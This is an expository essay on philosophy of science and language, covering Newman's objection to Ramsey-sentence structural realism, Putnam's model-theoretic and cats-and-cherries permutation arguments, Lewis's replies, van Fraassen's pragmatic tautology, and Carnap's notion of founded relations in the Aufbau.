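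The map φ is much more constrained than ψ. Suppose we draw three dots, mark two of them, and draw an arrow from each of the letters p and q to a different marked dot. This drawing is a model of the theory on which each clicking counter has its own electron. We could pair the dots with the counters in six ways, but only two of these match the marked dots with the clicking counters, so φ has to be one of those two. Nothing limits how we pair p and q with unobserved things, so ψ can be any bijection. An observational constraint requires a mapping to preserve the observable facts, as φ must here.

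### How much empirical content remains

Worrall, in *Miracles and Models* (2007), restated Newman's objection in order to reject it. In his version, the critics claim that a Ramsey sentence amounts "in essence to a mere cardinality constraint", and that real theories obviously require more of the world. Ketland replied, in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, that this claim isn't Newman's objection and that it contradicts the theorem. A Ramsey sentence can be false because of what we observe, as the silence of counter c showed. It reduces to a condition on the number of things, along with the requirement that the theory have a model of that size, only if we replace every term with a variable, including the observational ones.

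Ketland also states the objection in terms of constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate, or correct about everything observable. By the theorem, believing the theory's Ramsey sentence adds only a claim about the number of unobservable objects. Structural realists wanted a position halfway between van Fraassen's and full belief in electrons, but their position is almost the same as his.

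In *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, Zahar (2004) argues that more is left than this. He thinks Russell made an easily corrected mistake when he used observations to infer the structure of the world and then left them out of his description of it. If we keep the observational words, the Ramsey sentence can be refuted. Zahar also argues that we can't cleanly separate its observational content from the rest. In his example, F and K are observational words, T is theoretical, and the theory is that all Fs are Ts and all Ts are Ks. The Ramsey sentence is that there is some property that all Fs have and only Ks have. This is equivalent to "all Fs are Ks", because if all Fs are Ks, F itself is such a property.

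Suppose, Zahar continues, that we have examined every observable thing in the world and found that each is both F and K. It doesn't logically follow that all Fs are Ks, because our reports don't rule out things we haven't listed. So the Ramsey sentence goes beyond the reports. We could count "all Fs are Ks" as part of the theory's observational content, but then to claim that the Ramsey sentence follows from that content is only to claim that it follows from itself.

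This is a fair point against an empiricist who believes only reports of particular observations. But van Fraassen's empiricist believes that the theory is right about everything observable, including things nobody ever examines. Ketland's theorem likewise requires the model to match the whole observable world. If "all Fs are Ks" is about observable things, then anyone who thinks the theory is empirically adequate already believes it, and the Ramsey sentence adds nothing. Ketland accuses Worrall of relying on the same narrow definition of empiricism. Zahar's example even illustrates the complaint, since the theory seemed to give information about T, and "all Fs are Ks" contains none of it. Zahar would have a stronger case if F and K could also apply to things that nobody can observe.

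Some structural realists avoid Ramsey sentences and say that a mathematical model represents the world. They might say that the world has the structure of Minkowski space-time, the four-dimensional space-time of special relativity. Ketland argues that such a claim is in effect a Ramsey sentence, because it means that there are relations under which some part of the world is isomorphic to the model. It is therefore true as long as the world has at least as many members as there are real numbers. He allows that the claim is substantial if reality has certain basic relations of its own and the model has to match them.

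### Words for both observed and unobserved things

Ketland admits that his division of relations into three kinds is artificial. A thumb is part of a hand, blood cells are parts of a thumb, and molecules are parts of blood cells. In ordinary English "part of" means the same thing in all three cases, but in the two-sorted language it becomes three relations, because thumbs and hands are observable and blood cells and molecules aren't. The Ramsey sentence keeps "part of" for thumbs and hands and replaces the other two relations with variables.

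A structural realist can refuse to split the relation. If we learned what "part of" means from thumbs and hands, and it keeps that meaning when we apply it to molecules, the term "part of" should stay in the Ramsey sentence throughout. Newman's remedy, causal proximity, was a relation of this kind, and so was the co-punctuality in Russell's letter.

This reply prevents the collapse. If "hits" keeps its meaning in the theory of the three counters, specks of dust in another galaxy no longer make the Ramsey sentence true, because they don't hit anything here. The sentence is true only if one thing hits a and another hits b. Ketland agrees that when observational words also apply to unobservable things, facts that nobody could observe can make the "observational" part of a theory true or false. Someone who believes such a theory's Ramsey sentence therefore believes more than van Fraassen's empiricist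 does.

The assumption that we understand the relation is hard to justify. Demopoulos and Friedman complain that Russell's original theory didn't allow us to be acquainted with relations between perceived and unperceived things, and that we are told of this acquaintance only when the theory gets into trouble. They would want a better account of acquaintance before accepting this. We learned what hitting is by watching such things as hailstones strike windows. An electron doesn't strike a counter in quite the same way, so someone has to explain what the two cases have in common. A structural realist who can explain it knows one thing about the unobservable world that isn't structure. This seems a reasonable concession, because a single relation of this kind is enough to make the theory's claims about electrons false in some circumstances.

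### Adding physical necessity

Melia and Saatsi, in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content* (2006), looked for a way to strengthen the Ramsey sentence without interpreting any particular theoretical word. They considered restricting its variables to certain properties, such as natural, intrinsic or qualitative ones. They objected to natural properties because scientists keep revising which properties count as natural. Being green and being hot once seemed natural, but it turned out that things can be green, or hot, by having any of several different underlying properties. They found other restrictions too weak to exclude every trivial interpretation.

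They preferred to add expressions such as "it is physically necessary that". In their example, which Smithson describes, the theory is that a thing has a certain theoretical property exactly when it has an observable property I. The ordinary Ramsey sentence requires only that some property belong to exactly the things that have I. The strengthened one is:

There is a property X such that it is physically necessary that a thing has X exactly when it has I.

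We can treat the counters in the same way by requiring a property E and a relation H for which it is physically necessary that a counter clicks exactly when something with E bears H to it. The list that pairs u with a and v with b fails this test because counter c could have clicked, and if it had, the list would still have contained no partner for it.

One objection is that physical necessity excludes trivial relations only if we also restrict the variables, which Melia and Saatsi had hoped to avoid. Suppose counters a, b and c have unobserved partners u, v and w respectively. Let E be the property of being u, v or w, and say that a thing bears H to a counter when it is that counter's partner and the counter clicks. By definition, in any possible situation where these things exist, a counter clicks exactly when its partner bears H to it. H therefore passes the test of physical necessity,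 although the partners have nothing to do with the clicks. We could exclude H by denying that it is a genuine relation between things and counters, but that would restrict the variables again.

Smithson also argues that claims about physical necessity are no safer from the pessimistic induction than claims about the ether. Physicists once thought Newton's law of gravitation held for any two massive bodies, and they now think it breaks down for extremely massive ones. Fresnel's equations fail when the light is very intense. Smithson then asks how a structural realist would know which expression to add. The spin of an electron and the force on it in a magnetic field seem to be correlated by a law of nature, whereas being water and being H₂O seem to go together with strict necessity. If we had only the Ramsey sentence of an unfamiliar theory, we couldn't tell which kind of connection was involved.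 We would have to know what the theoretical words meant, and structural realists say we have no grounds for accepting those meanings.

Ruyant argues in *Structural Realism or Modal Empiricism?* that even a successful appeal to necessity would turn structural realism into modal empiricism. According to modal empiricism, a good theory is right about what we would observe in circumstances that never arise, as well as in those that do. This is a stricter standard than van Fraassen's, but a theory that met it still wouldn't give us knowledge of the unobservable world's structure.

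Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, doubts that the Ramsey sentence is worth defending. If it expressed a theory's structural content, two theories would have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. He argues that this criterion gives an implausible account of structural content, even if we restrict the variables.

### Back to miracles

Smithson thinks structural realists already have an answer in the no-miracles argument. Fresnel's theory successfully predicted a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small disc. Structural realists believe this success would be miraculous unless some unobservable relations had the structure in Fresnel's theory and caused the spot to appear. Relations that we make up by listing pairs have nothing to do with the spot, so they can't be the relations that the argument supports. A structural realist therefore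 makes two claims, that some unobservable relations have the structure S, and that the no-miracles argument gives us evidence for them. Smithson accepts that the first claim is trivial on its own, but says the combination isn't.

He adds the second claim to the Ramsey sentence with a new predicate, N, which applies to a fact when the no-miracles argument provides direct evidence for it. One law in his example is that a pea plant with at least one gene for tallness is tall. The amended Ramsey sentence is roughly that there are unobservable properties and relations which fit this law, and that the no-miracles argument directly supports the fact that they do. N has to keep its meaning, because if we turned it into a variable as well, we could make up a property to satisfy it.

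The word "direct" blocks an objection. Suppose the success of a theory is evidence that there are enough unobservable things. Trivial relations with the structure S then exist automatically, so the argument seems to support them too. Smithson replies by comparing this to astronomers who have evidence for a certain arrangement of planets and infer from it that there are eight. They could then define all sorts of relations among eight planets, but their evidence would support those relations only indirectly.

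Smithson says that his proposal requires less than Melia and Saatsi's, since structural realists like Worrall already accept the no-miracles argument. Critics of that argument include van Fraassen, who explains the success of current theories by saying that scientists discard unsuccessful ones, and others who object that we don't know how common approximately true theories are. Smithson concludes only that if the no-miracles argument is sound, it answers Newman.

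Even this is doubtful, because the argument starts from the premise that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were wrong about the structure of the unobservable world. If "has structure S" only means that some relation or other gives the world that structure, then any theory with true observational consequences and the right number of objects is right about the structure (leaving aside the gap that Ketland found). Two such theories can disagree completely about what causes the spot. For the premise to support the argument, "structure" has to mean the structure of the relations that caused the spot. Smithson does describe the relations as causes, which excludes the made-up ones. But causation here connects unobserved things with observed ones, and his answer assumes that we already understand it. Newman's remedy depends on the same assumption, although many people will find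 it easier to accept for causation than for "hits".

### What observation fixes

In *Cosmology as Representation* (2026), the physicist Stefano Profumo avoids the problem with the weaker claim that cosmology establishes only the patterns that every empirically adequate model has to reproduce. One is the series of peaks in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that reaches us from the early universe. A model with cold dark matter and a model with modified gravity may produce similar peaks by different mechanisms. Profumo is a realist about the peaks but agnostic about dark matter particles.

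Profumo replies to Newman that such patterns are "empirically anchored". The peaks are a specific pattern in measured temperatures, so it isn't enough for some relation or other to have the right form. This is correct, and the pattern could have been different. But it doesn't conflict with Ketland's theorem, because an empirically correct model already has to reproduce whatever is observable. Profumo says he goes further than van Fraassen, since he regards the patterns, and the limits on what our data can distinguish, as objective features of the world. That doesn't bring back any claim about the unobserved mechanism, and Worrall wanted to defend such a claim when he said Fresnel had got the structure of light right.

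Keeping observational words fixed therefore protects a theory's content about observable things. A theory that implies that c clicks is false, whatever relations we choose among unobserved things. The protection extends to an unobserved thing if we understand some relation between it and something we observe. If we know what "hits" means and exactly one thing hits a, then "the thing that hits a" refers to it, even if we know nothing else about it. Without such a relation, we can swap unobserved things for one another. If we change the theoretical and mixed relations to match, every sentence of the theory keeps its truth value and the observed clicks stay the same.

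## Putnam's permutation of cats and cherries

Structural realists who use Ramsey sentences reinterpret "electron" but assume that "clicks" keeps its ordinary meaning. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam asked how any word comes to mean one thing and not another. He argued that, on many realists' view of language, "cat" is as open to reinterpretation as "electron".

### Could an ideal theory be false?

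In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) attacked a view he called metaphysical realism, which he admitted he had been attached to himself. Metaphysical realists believe that the world exists independently of how we describe it. They also think that each word refers to a definite thing or kind of thing, and that a theory is true if those things are as it describes them, whether or not we can check. For example, we could all be brains in a vat, with a machine supplying our experiences. A theory could then pass every test we devised, be as simple and elegant as we liked, and still be false.

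Putnam thought that followers of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce believe only that there is an ideal theory for inquiry to aim at, while metaphysical realists also hold that such a theory could be false. He therefore tried to show that it makes no sense to suppose an ideal theory false.

### An interpretation that makes the theory true

Let T be an ideal theory stated in first-order logic. It is consistent, agrees with every observation as far as anyone can tell, and is complete, meaning that for every sentence in its language, it implies either that sentence or its negation. Putnam assumes that the world contains infinitely many things and that T implies this.

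Since T is consistent, it has a model, and the model must be infinite. By a theorem of model theory, a first-order theory with a countable vocabulary and an infinite model has models of every infinite size. So we can choose a model M that has as many objects as the world. M doesn't have to have anything to do with the world, and its objects could all be numbers. We pair the objects in M with the things in the world and carry the relations of M across by the push-through construction. If "cat" is true of certain numbers in M, it is now true of whatever we paired with those numbers.

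Putnam calls the resulting assignment of things to words SAT. Every sentence of T is true in M, so it is also true of the world when we read it according to SAT. If the world is finite, the argument works provided that T has a model of the same size.

A realist will object that SAT isn't the intended interpretation, the one that assigns to our words the objects and relations we mean by them. Putnam asks what could make one interpretation the intended one when others make the same sentences true. Agreement with observation doesn't rule out SAT. If T contains "there is a cow in front of me now", it will look exactly as if there is a cow, and the sentence is also true under SAT. If observation counts against the sentence, T contains its negation, and the sentence is false under SAT. So SAT agrees with observation on every observation sentence, even if the things it assigns to "cow" aren't cows.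 It also makes the whole theory true. Putnam concludes that nothing disqualifies SAT, and that the supposition that T might be false "appears to collapse".

### Cats, cherries and quarks

SAT concerns only which sentences are true as things are. But someone who understands "a cat is on a mat" also knows in what other circumstances it would be true, and a realist might hope that this knowledge settles what "cat" refers to. Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that it doesn't. He considered all possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been, and defined two new words, "cat*" and "mat*", by cases:

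| In a possible world where ... | a cat* is | a mat* is | Is a cat* on a mat*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) some cat is on some mat, and some cherry is on some tree | a cherry | a tree | Yes, since some cherry is on some tree |
| (b) some cat is on some mat, and no cherry is on any tree | a cat | a mat | Yes, since some cat is on some mat |
| (c) no cat is on any mat | a cherry | a quark | No, since no cherry is ever on a quark |

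Putnam uses quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, only because nothing like a cherry could sit on one. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes a version in which quarks are the cats* in case (c). Either choice works if no cat* is then on a mat*.

"A cat is on a mat" and "a cat* is on a mat*" are both true in cases (a) and (b) and false in case (c). They have the same truth value in every possible world, so we could read "cat" as cat* and "mat" as mat* without changing the conditions under which the first sentence is true. Our world belongs to case (a), because some cats are on mats and some cherries are on trees. On the new reading, "cat" therefore refers to cherries in our world.

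If we reinterpreted only these two words, the truth values of some other sentences would change. Some cats purr, for instance, but no cherries do. We therefore have to reinterpret "purrs" as well, along with every other word that would cause such a change. Abbott and Hauser note that Putnam proved this can be done in general. For each possible world, we choose a permutation, which is a bijection from a set to itself. In our world, it might swap every cat with a different cherry. We then apply the permutation to the extension of every word, so that "cat" applies to the chosen cherries and "purrs" applies to those cherries whose partners purr. The old and new interpretations are isomorphic in every possible world, so each sentence is true in the same possible worlds as before.

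In a small language, one can sometimes do this by changing a single word, although Abbott and Hauser doubt that this is ever possible. Suppose that only A is tall in Newman's ring of four acquaintances, and that the language has just the words "knows" and "tall". If we let "tall" apply only to B instead, no sentence changes its truth value, because a rotation of the ring takes A to B and leaves the extension of "knows" unchanged. In a language with enough words to distinguish everybody, we would have to change several words together.

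Even in ordinary English, the truth conditions of one sentence don't determine what its parts mean. Abbott and Hauser point out that "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" are true in exactly the same circumstances, although "taller" and "shorter" mean different things. We can use other sentences to work out which word means which, but not after Putnam's permutation, because he reinterprets the whole language at once.

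The permutation never makes a false sentence true, so it doesn't show that an ideal theory must be true. It shows that two people can agree about the truth value of every sentence in every possible world and still disagree about what the words refer to. Wolfgang Schwarz stresses that Putnam's critic David Lewis was more worried by the other paradox, about whether our total theory could be false. Someone could accept that reference is somewhat indeterminate and still insist that an ideal theory might be false.

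### How much of the model stays the same

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) credits Newman with anticipating the argument about ideal theories, except for a mathematical detail about the size of the world. Newman and Putnam both copy relations from one set of objects to another, but they start from different information.

Newman starts from a structure W, so two models count as the same only if they are isomorphic. Putnam starts from a list of first-order sentences, and any two models are equally good if the same sentences are true in both.

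This is a weaker requirement, as Ketland's example of the whole numbers illustrates. Someone who knows that the world has the structure of the whole numbers knows that no extra objects come after them all, but the first-order truths about the numbers don't rule out such objects. First-order sentences also can't distinguish one infinite size from another, so on Putnam's argument an ideal theory can't be wrong even about how many things an infinite world contains. The difference disappears for a complete theory with a finite model. It also disappears in the example of the cats and cherries, where a permutation always produces an isomorphic copy, so the permutation argument would work just as well against someone who knew the structure of the world completely.

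Newman left physics with one fact, the number of events. Putnam doubted that even this is independent of how we describe the world. He imagined a world that is just a straight line. On one description, the line contains points as well as segments. On another, it contains only segments with rational end points, and everything else is a logical construction out of those. The rational segments can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the points can't, so the two descriptions differ in how many objects there are. If both are equally good descriptions of the same line, as Putnam thought many realists would admit, the number of objects depends on which one we choose.

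### From "true on some interpretation" to "true"

Neither Lewis nor van Fraassen disputes the mathematics. Lewis calls it "pretty trivial" and thinks the theorem about infinite sizes adds little, because even a proof that an ideal theory can be wrong only about how many things there are would be incredible. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), whose main title comes from Lewis, van Fraassen grants that the argument is right but adds that "What is not clear is just what it is right about."

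Both accept that T is true on some interpretation, and both reject the conclusion that T is therefore true. Van Fraassen shows how large the gap is with a language whose only non-logical word is "water" and a theory that says infinitely many things are water and infinitely many aren't. If the universe has only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is made of them, the theory is false. We can still make it true in an infinite world by letting "water" apply to things that aren't water. We can do this even if the theory has to agree with everything anyone ever says about whether a particular thing is water, because people make only finitely many such statements and infinitely many things are left to assign as we like. The argument works for this theory only if nothing else makes "water" refer to water.

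Lewis thinks that Putnam relies on a mistaken account of reference. To explain it, he starts with a more modest account, which he calls local descriptivism and thinks is largely correct. Suppose a detective announces that Jack the Ripper did certain things. The name is new, but we already understand the other words, so "Jack the Ripper" refers to whoever fits the description. The fit doesn't have to be perfect, and there may be two equally good candidates. Lewis mentions Hartry Field's example of the word "mass" in Newton's physics, which Field thought referred partly to each of two quantities that later physicists distinguished. The detective can also introduce several names together, such as Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher, by saying what each did and how the two are related.

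Local descriptivism doesn't tell us how the old words got their reference. Global descriptivism, as Lewis calls it, treats the whole vocabulary in the same way, so that all our words refer to whatever makes our total theory come out true, or as nearly true as possible. But then there are no old words left to limit the choice of referents, so almost any world contains things that fit almost any theory. Someone who held this view would be like the theorist in a joke Lewis tells, who answers every counterexample by saying that he intended his words to be understood so that there were no counterexamples.

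If global descriptivism is true, an ideal theory can't be false unless it is wrong about the number of things. Lewis finds this so hard to believe that he rejects global descriptivism. He says there must be some further constraint on reference, even if we never find out what it is. He also points out that the proof doesn't require the theory to be ideal, since even a consistent theory that nobody would accept has a model. He suggests that Putnam may have had in mind a version of global descriptivism on which our words refer to whatever fits the improved theory that inquiry would eventually reach.

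### "Just more theory"

Many realists believe that causation supplies the constraint, since we use the word "cat" because of our dealings with cats, not cherries. Putnam replied in 1977 that if it is puzzling how "cat" can refer to one definite class of things, it is equally puzzling how "causes" can refer to one definite relation. Abbott and Hauser quote his 1980 statement of the same point, that including a causal theory of reference in our theory of the world "is just adding more theory".

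An example shows what he means. Lewis writes of a cat called Nana. Suppose that she caused us to start using the name "Nana". Let f be a permutation that swaps Nana with a certain cherry and leaves everything else where it is, including our uses of words. We reinterpret the language by carrying every word along f, so that "Nana" refers to the cherry. The word "causes" now stands for a new relation, cause*:

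x causes* y exactly when f(x) causes f(y).

(Since f only swaps two things, applying it twice changes nothing, so this is the same as carrying causation along f.) Nana caused our uses of "Nana", so the cherry causes* them, and the sentence "Nana caused our uses of 'Nana'" is true on the new interpretation. Every other truth in a causal theory of reference is preserved too, so adding that theory to T doesn't exclude the cherry.

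Lewis replies that the realist's constraint requires a word to stand in the right causal relation to what it refers to, and that the realist never proposed to exclude interpretations by adding sentences to T. The cherry causes* our uses of "Nana" but doesn't cause them, so the interpretation violates the constraint however many sentences about causation it makes true. In Lewis's terms, an interpretation must conform to the constraint C itself, not just make our theory of C come true.

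Putnam can ask what the realist means by "really cause". Lewis admits that no answer will satisfy someone who keeps asking this, because every answer uses words, and the questioner can ask what determines their reference. He follows Michael Devitt, who thought that the realist might lose such a debate and still have correctly described how words refer, using words that refer in that same way.

A photograph, by comparison, is of Nana rather than another cat that looks just like her because light from Nana reached the camera. This explanation would be true even if nobody had a theory of photography, and light can form an image before we settle what the word "light" refers to. Words may be too unlike photographs for the same kind of explanation to work, but showing that would take an argument about words, not just the observation that we have to state the explanation in words.

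Lewis sees one good reason to take the "just more theory" reply seriously. We like to think our words refer as they do because we decided they should. If so, a causal constraint holds only because we adopted it. The decision to adopt it is something we say or think, so it becomes part of our total theory, and Putnam can reinterpret it with the rest. Lewis concludes that what we say and think doesn't settle how our words get their reference. A realist who wants to use the causal constraint against Putnam has to treat it as a fact about how words relate to things, whether or not anyone chose it.

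Lewis also accuses Putnam of applying the reply selectively. Putnam allowed that people who believe in a mysterious power to grasp things directly would escape his argument, although their view is scientifically disreputable. But if Putnam can reinterpret "causes", he can also reinterpret "directly grasps". Lewis doesn't see why catching Nana in a supernatural ray would help fix reference if holding her in our hands doesn't.

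This defence shows that a causal constraint could work, but Lewis didn't rely on one. He thought causal theories of reference fail in some cases, and he preferred to include causal information in the descriptions we associate with words. Putnam can reinterpret those descriptions too, so Lewis needed a different constraint. He held that some classes, such as cats, are better candidates for reference than arbitrary ones because they reflect real similarities in the world. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, describes Lewis as defending a modified version of global descriptivism. Lewis rejected only the claim that global descriptivism is the whole truth about reference.

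### Speaking one's own language

Van Fraassen believes that Putnam and Lewis go wrong by treating our own language as if it were somebody else's. He agrees that the argument applies to anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language, since nothing they have could lead them to a unique translation. Putnam's conclusion is alarming only if we are in the same position with English.

Putnam tells us to choose a model M and map its objects onto the world. Van Fraassen asks whether we can. A perfect geometrical sphere has infinitely many coordinate systems, but we can't pick out one point as the North Pole, because nothing distinguishes it from the others. We can do so on the Earth because we have other ways to identify places. Similarly, there are many bijections from M to the world, but to specify one, and so to specify SAT, we must be able to describe the things in the world.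 But if we can describe them, we can also say whether SAT assigns cats to "cat", and if it doesn't, it is the wrong interpretation.

Putnam could answer that the bijections exist whether or not anyone can specify them. Van Fraassen accepts this but says it doesn't help, because every interpretation on which T is true may assign something other than cats to "cat", or get some other word wrong. In that case T is false. To say this we have to use "cat" with its ordinary meaning, but Putnam also relied on ordinary English to state his argument.

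Van Fraassen calls the sentence "'cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. Someone whose language includes the word "cat" can't coherently deny it, but it isn't a necessary truth, because "cat" might have denoted rats if English had developed differently. Piet, a Dutch speaker, can ask in Dutch whether "cat" is a word for *katten*, and answering him requires investigating how English speakers use the word. An English speaker who asks in English whether "cat" is a word for cats has nothing left to find out. In van Fraassen's view, people who ask what ties our words to their referents have confused Piet's question with the English speaker's.

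Putnam's own response resembles van Fraassen's in one respect. He recommended what he called internal realism, according to which "'cow' refers to cows" follows from the definition of "refers", and there is no further fact about whether a theory has a unique intended interpretation. But Putnam also held that we understand a sentence by knowing what would confirm it, whereas van Fraassen leaves the explanation of how people speak meaningfully to psychology and other empirical sciences.

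He also rejects the question that led Lewis to global descriptivism. If local descriptivism explained how each new word got its reference, from 1900 back to the earliest languages, there would be no further question about language as a whole. If it couldn't explain the earliest words, we would need to replace it with a better theory of how languages grow. Either way, we wouldn't need global descriptivism or Lewis's alternative to it.

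This is a convincing answer to someone who says that, for all we know, our word "cat" refers to cherries, but a less convincing reason to stop asking why "cat" refers to cats. Van Fraassen admits that it could have referred to bats, so something about the way English developed must explain why it refers to cats instead. Even if that question is empirical, it still needs an answer, and a good one would probably mention the causes of our uses of "cat", as realists have said all along. His reply is also limited to the speaker's own language. We can't work out what a stranger's words refer to from the fact that our own word "cat" denotes cats, and we need some evidence besides the sentences that the stranger accepts.

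### Why prefer truth?

Shamik Dasgupta argued in 2018 that a problem like Putnam's remains even if Lewis is right about reference. He used the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Dasgupta replaces a whole network of the realist's concepts with counterparts related to the originals as "grue" is related to "green". These concepts include the value of describing the world in some terms rather than others.

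A theory is true* when it is true under SAT. The ideal theory T is certain to be true*, but Lewis can insist that it may still be false, because SAT assigns things to words arbitrarily, disregarding the real similarities among those things. Some people might want their theories to be true* and not care whether they are true. Lewis would say that they are missing the real divisions in the world. They could answer that we are missing the real* divisions, and that our way of describing things lacks value*. Each group is right in its own terms, so it is hard to say what makes our standard objectively better than theirs.

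Lewis's reply to "just more theory" doesn't help here, because Dasgupta's challenge doesn't depend on reinterpreting anyone's words. We can grant that "cat" refers to cats and that T is false, and still ask why that should matter to us. A realist might respond that we can invent a rival standard for anything, including good reasoning and good evidence, and that this doesn't show the ordinary standard is arbitrary. That seems right, but Lewis still has to explain what makes some classes more natural than others, and why a theory is better for describing the world in terms of the more natural ones.

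## Carnap, Lewis and the appeal to natural relations

The idea of admitting only natural relations predates Lewis. The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1928) proposed a version of it in *The Logical Structure of the World*, the same year that Newman dismissed one. In the *Aufbau*, as the book is usually known from its German title, Carnap tried to define the concepts of every science from a single relation. He wanted the definitions to mention only structure, but near the end he saw that far too many relations would satisfy them.

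### Defining things by their structure

Carnap started from one person's stream of experience and divided it into elementary experiences, each of which includes everything the person is aware of at a moment. His basic relation, recollected similarity (Rs), holds from experience x to experience y when x came earlier and the person remembers it as similar to y in some respect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau* supplement, x includes dark blue at the upper left of the visual field, and y includes light blue at the middle left.

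People's experiences differ, so Carnap had to explain how science could be objective on this basis. He answered that people can share knowledge of structure even if they can't share what an experience is like. He compared this to a railway map of Europe and Asia with no names or distances. We can work out which station each dot represents by finding the junctions where the most lines meet, counting the stations between them and comparing the counts with the real network. Carnap held that if two stations still can't be told apart after we have tried every relation known to science, they are indistinguishable for science.

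He defined the visual sense in this way, as the only sense whose qualities vary in five dimensions. Two are for position in the visual field, and three are for hue, saturation and brightness. (Goodman later pointed out that this definition fails, because the standard notion of dimension gives every finite collection dimension zero.)

We can use the railway map because we know that its lines stand for railways. If we knew only that some relation or other joins the cities in this pattern, we could label the dots however we liked. Carnap's definitions depended in the same way on Rs, which was undefined. He thought that a purely structural statement should contain only logical symbols, so he had to eliminate Rs as well.

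### Founded relations

Carnap's plan was to find a sufficiently complex empirical truth about Rs and replace Rs in it with a variable. The truth might be that colours form a three-dimensional arrangement. If Γ(R) is the result, the definition, which Demopoulos and Friedman set out in symbols, is:

Rs = the relation R such that Γ(R).

This works only if Γ is true of exactly one relation. Carnap first argued that if another relation replaced Rs, the more advanced definitions would almost certainly be empty and the empirical truths would no longer hold. He then saw that this argument assumes the other relation isn't an arbitrary list of pairs. If we apply any permutation of the elementary experiences to the pairs in Rs, the resulting relation is isomorphic to Rs, so Γ is true of it too.

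Suppose someone has just three experiences, of a blue sky, then a blue sea, then the sound of a bell. The sea reminds them of the sky, and they notice no other similarity, so Rs holds only from sky to sea. Its structure is a single arrow between two of three things. Each of the 3! = 6 permutations of the experiences gives a different arrow, so five other relations have the same structure as Rs. One of them holds only from sky to bell.

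Carnap therefore required the relation to be founded, which means that it corresponds to an "experienceable, 'natural'" relation. The pairs in a founded relation have something in common that a person can experience. His amended definition was:

Rs = the relation R such that R is founded and Γ(R).

This excludes the arrow from sky to bell, but it may leave more than one relation. The arrow from sea to sky corresponds to "x reminds the person of y", which seems just as natural as Rs and has the same structure in this example. A richer Γ might distinguish the two, but the three dimensions of colour wouldn't, because Carnap built his colours from a version of Rs that ignores its direction. He would have needed a truth about Rs that depends on which experience came first.

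### Is foundedness part of logic?

Carnap had wanted to use only logical symbols, and "founded" was a new symbol that he considered undefinable. He suggested it might count as a basic concept of logic because it applies to every subject matter, though he didn't regard the problem as solved. He also told readers they could skip the three sections of the book where he discussed it.

Demopoulos and Friedman call it absurd to treat the amended definition as purely logical. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, reply to Carnap that a general concept needn't be logical. The concept of an object, for example, is just as general but arguably isn't part of logic. They add that logical notions hold whatever the facts are, and so couldn't exclude any interpretation of a structure.

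The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point using a test proposed by the logician Alfred Tarski, under which a notion is logical only if it doesn't distinguish between isomorphic cases. "Consists of a single arrow" passes because it is true of all six relations in the example, but "founded" fails because it is true of the arrow from sky to sea and false of the arrow from sky to bell. Carnap couldn't have fixed this by choosing a better notion, because he needed one that would separate Rs from its isomorphic copies, and any such notion fails Tarski's test. The encyclopedia mentions an attempt by the philosopher Fraser MacBride to make Carnap's view plausible on the *Aufbau*'s own assumptions, but says that nobody in recent work on logical concepts would count foundedness as one.

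Demopoulos and Friedman wonder why Carnap needed a definition at all, since he could have just said that there is a relation R such that Γ(R), which is Newman's formula again. They suggest that the formula might have seemed less empty to someone who accepted Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921), in which logic doesn't settle how many things there are and doesn't include set theory. The formula might then count as an empirical statement. This wouldn't have helped Carnap much, because he assumed that there are finitely many elementary experiences, whose pairs anyone can list.

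Carnap's other definitions don't depend on this last step. If "Rs" keeps its ordinary meaning, statements about the structure of someone's experience can be true or false, and may apply to many people whose experiences differ in other ways. Carnap later applied the structural treatment to theoretical terms but not observational ones, as modern defenders of Ramsey sentences do.

### Lewis's degrees of naturalness

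Lewis didn't need to call naturalness a logical notion, because he wasn't trying to describe the world in purely logical terms. He took his reply to Putnam from Gary Merrill, who published it in 1980 as advice to realists, though he wasn't one himself. Merrill proposed that an interpretation is acceptable only if it assigns genuine relations to our predicates. *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (Janssen-Lauret and MacBride 2019) quotes a 1978 letter in which Lewis praised a draft of Merrill's paper and said that realists were entitled to use the distinction between genuine relations and others.

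In Lewis's metaphysics there is a property for every set of possible things, however miscellaneous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes his remark that properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". A few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and Lewis expected physics to identify them. Any other property is more natural the more simply we can define it in terms of those. Merrill had treated relations as either genuine or not, but Lewis thought naturalness came in degrees. He ranked the class of silver things as most natural, then metal things, green things and grue things, but considered even the grue things far more natural than most classes.

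Lewis proposed that the right interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making what people say true and assigning natural things to their words. Suppose that some villagers have made twenty remarks about animals. They called ten animals cats, but one of the ten was a fox that they saw at dusk. They also said, correctly, that ten dogs and hens were not cats. The table compares three possible meanings of "cat":

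| "Cat" means | True remarks | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| a cat | 19 of 20 | moderate |
| one of the ten animals they called cats | 20 of 20 | very low |
| a thing that has mass | 10 of 20 | very high |

If truth were all that mattered, "cat" would refer to the ten animals on the list, and the villagers would have been right about the fox. If they later called an eleventh animal a cat, a longer list would make that true too. Judged by naturalness alone, "cat" would mean a thing that has mass. Lewis would say that "cat" refers to cats because they fit best when truth and naturalness are considered together, so the villagers were wrong about the fox.

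This also explains why people had words for cats and stones long before they had words for the properties of quarks, even though those properties are more natural. Usage can outweigh naturalness, as with "grue", which refers to grue things because Goodman introduced it that way. Lewis admitted that the terms of the trade-off are vague and that some words will therefore have several equally good interpretations.

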